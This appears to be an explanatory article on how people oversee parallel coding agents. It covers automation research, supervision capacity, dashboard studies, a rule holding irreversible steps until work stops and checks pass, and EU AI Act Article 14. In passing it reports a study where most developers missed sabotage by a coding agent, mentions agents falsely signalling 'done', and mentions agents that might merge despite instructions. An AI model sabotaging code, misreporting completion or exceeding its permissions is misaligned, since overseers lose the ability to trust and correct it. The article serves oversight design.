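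Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny.

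Whether exiting a session stops its work depends on the kind of session. When a user is attached to a background session, typing /exit or pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt only detaches them, and the work continues. In an ordinary terminal session, exiting while subagents are running brings up a warning that their work will stop.

A user can stop a background session by typing /stop or pressing Ctrl+X in the list. Pressing Ctrl+X again within two seconds deletes the session and, according to Anthropic, any separate working copy Claude created for it, including uncommitted changes. A user who presses twice in a hurry could lose half-finished edits they needed to inspect.

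### Why people lose track

Researchers studied how people supervise automation in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People monitor badly because they can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens, and the skills they need to take over fade without practice.

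In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system that took over different amounts of the work and then failed. Participants who had kept more control lost less of their understanding of the situation, and those with a poorer understanding took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to participants passively receiving decisions instead of making them.

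A user who has delegated the payment-library upgrade is in a similar position at minute 20, when two tests fail in code the user didn't write, after edits the user didn't see.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely monitored coding agents in real time. The developers mostly reviewed the results afterwards, using shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on passing tests would have misled the user at minute 7.

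Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. Longer background work needs more monitoring, but the interviews don't show whether these developers would have monitored it that closely.

People can put effort into checking an agent's work and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding the defects varied substantially. A user who spent ten minutes rereading T's report instead of rerunning the tests would likewise be checking the wrong evidence.

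Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that repeated approval requests wear down people's attention, and that delegation wears down the skills they need to judge the agents' work. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users who approve anything fluent teach the agents to produce fluent summaries that are easy to skim.

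This position paper reviews other research and presents no new experiment. The evidence it cites for lasting loss of skill includes self-reports and early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible but untested.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. Still, there is some evidence of adaptation. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be moving their attention from routine approvals to signs of trouble. However, they can only respond to trouble they can see, and they may not see a subagent that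 is still running after the task is reported as done.

An employer can test whether a supervisor's attention is slipping by planting known errors in an agent's work and seeing whether the supervisor finds them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors by giving the supervisor a break, different work or more training. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge performance.

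### How many agents can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offer a simple estimate for robots that also works for software agents. Let N be the time an agent can work well without attention and I the time a person must then spend on it. The number of agents one person can keep busy, called the fan-out, is

F = (N + I) / I.

Suppose each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's time to answer its question. The number of agents that person can supervise, F, is (12 + 3)/3, or 5. If the person also spends 6 minutes checking the agent's work each time, the time spent on each agent, I, rises to 9 minutes and F falls to (12 + 9)/9, or about 2.3, so the person can properly check the work of only two agents.

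Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that agents never need attention at the same time and that the person notices each request immediately. A false "done" signal breaks the second assumption, because the person stops looking for requests.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps. They first interviewed 14 people who often ran several coding sessions at once, most commonly three. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but these were the signals people missed most consistently.

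The researchers then built a tool that plans parallel work, keeps a log of each session and shows all the sessions on one dashboard. Sixteen developers did one set of six small coding tasks with the tool and another set without it, with 20 minutes for each set. The tool made a large difference to what they noticed and how much they got done, but not to how well they felt they could control the agents.

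| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents finished or needed attention (self-rating out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Feeling of control (self-rating out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (no significant difference) |

Nine of the 16 saw no difference between the set-ups in how easy it was to verify the agents' output, four found it easier with the tool and three found it easier without. One developer described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and said they were less likely to inspect the work deeply. The study didn't require code review, so the 63% rise in speed doesn't show that people could properly check work at that rate. The dashboard also gave each separate session its own card, and a subagent hidden behind its parent's row should be harder to notice.

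Supervisors can't read everything their agents write. Long and colleagues cite figures showing that a coding agent produces about 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. At those rates, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. Sabotage differs from an unfinished cleanup, but a warning that subagents are still running could also fail if users are free to ignore it.

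### A rule for irreversible steps

Since people will miss things, the harness should at least ensure that what they miss can still be put right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" provides no real control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters. Stopping the system afterwards may not help. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work when agents take irreversible actions. This leads to a rule:

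Every merge, deployment, payment and publication should wait until the task has no running or pending work, apart from declared items, and the required checks have passed on exactly what that step will use. A person should then approve the step.

For a merge, "exactly what the step will use" means a named version of the code, and for a payment it means the payee, amount and invoice. Some of these steps are partly reversible. A team can undo a merge, but colleagues may already have built on it. The rule should cover any step that is hard to undo.

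A mid-task permission prompt can't enforce this rule, because the task isn't quiescent while a subagent is waiting for an answer. C should instead put the proposed step in its report and end its turn. The user can approve the step once the other work has stopped and the checks have passed, and the harness can then carry it out.

The agents shouldn't hold the passwords or access rights that would let them skip the wait. According to Anthropic, Claude Code instructs background sessions working in their own copy of a repository never to merge or to push to the main branch, but lets them commit changes and push their own branches without asking. This is a weaker precaution, because withholding permission to merge would stop an agent from merging even if it ignored the instruction.

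Some tasks need an irreversible step halfway through, such as buying a dataset before analysing it. If the rule applied to the whole task, the purchase would have to wait for an analysis that can't start without the dataset. The user can avoid this by splitting the task into stages. All the work that bears on the purchase must stop and pass its checks before the purchase, and the analysis starts afterwards.

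A more serious objection is that waiting for every subagent removes the speed that parallel work was meant to gain. In the payment-library upgrade, this is largely true. The cleanup (C) finishes at minute 14 and a full test run takes six minutes, so the merge can't happen before minute 20, even if every test passes. Running the cleanup first and the tests afterwards would also take 20 minutes. Starting the tests (T) at minute 0 could reveal problems early, but it can't make the merge happen sooner, because the final tests depend on the cleanup.

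The result is different when the jobs are independent. Suppose three subagents each have a 14-minute job, followed by a six-minute check of the combined result. One after another, the jobs and the check take 3 × 14 + 6 = 48 minutes. In parallel, they take 14 + 6 = 20 minutes, even though the check waits for all three jobs to finish. The rule delays only the merge, so it preserves the 28 minutes saved by running the jobs in parallel and removes the apparent saving from merging unfinished work.

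One slow subagent could still delay the whole task. The user can then cancel it, confirm that it has stopped, check what remains and continue without it. If that would take too long in an emergency, such as a failing payment service, a person should be able to override the rule after seeing what is still running. A team that overrides the rule every week should find out why, since its checks may be too slow or its tasks too large.

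*Regulating AI Agents* also warns that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the value of autonomous agents. The rule limits this burden by applying only to a few steps. Subagents can edit separate copies of the code without asking anyone. The rule also replaces scattered approvals with one review of finished work, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce fatigue. But the work has to be small enough to review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across many files. Several small merges, each held until its own work has stopped, are therefore better than one large merge at the end. Developers may welcome the pause, since 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

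### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
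- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article applies only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as machinery, and systems for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A system that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, regardless of how many agents it used, but a coding assistant that upgrades a payment library normally wouldn't.

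The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Mitchell and colleagues object that governance rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Background subagents make oversight harder, because a person can't watch for anomalies in work that the display doesn't show. They also complicate the stop button, which has to cancel every subagent too. If pressing it at minute 7 ended only the parent's session, C and C1 would keep editing, so the system wouldn't have come to a halt.
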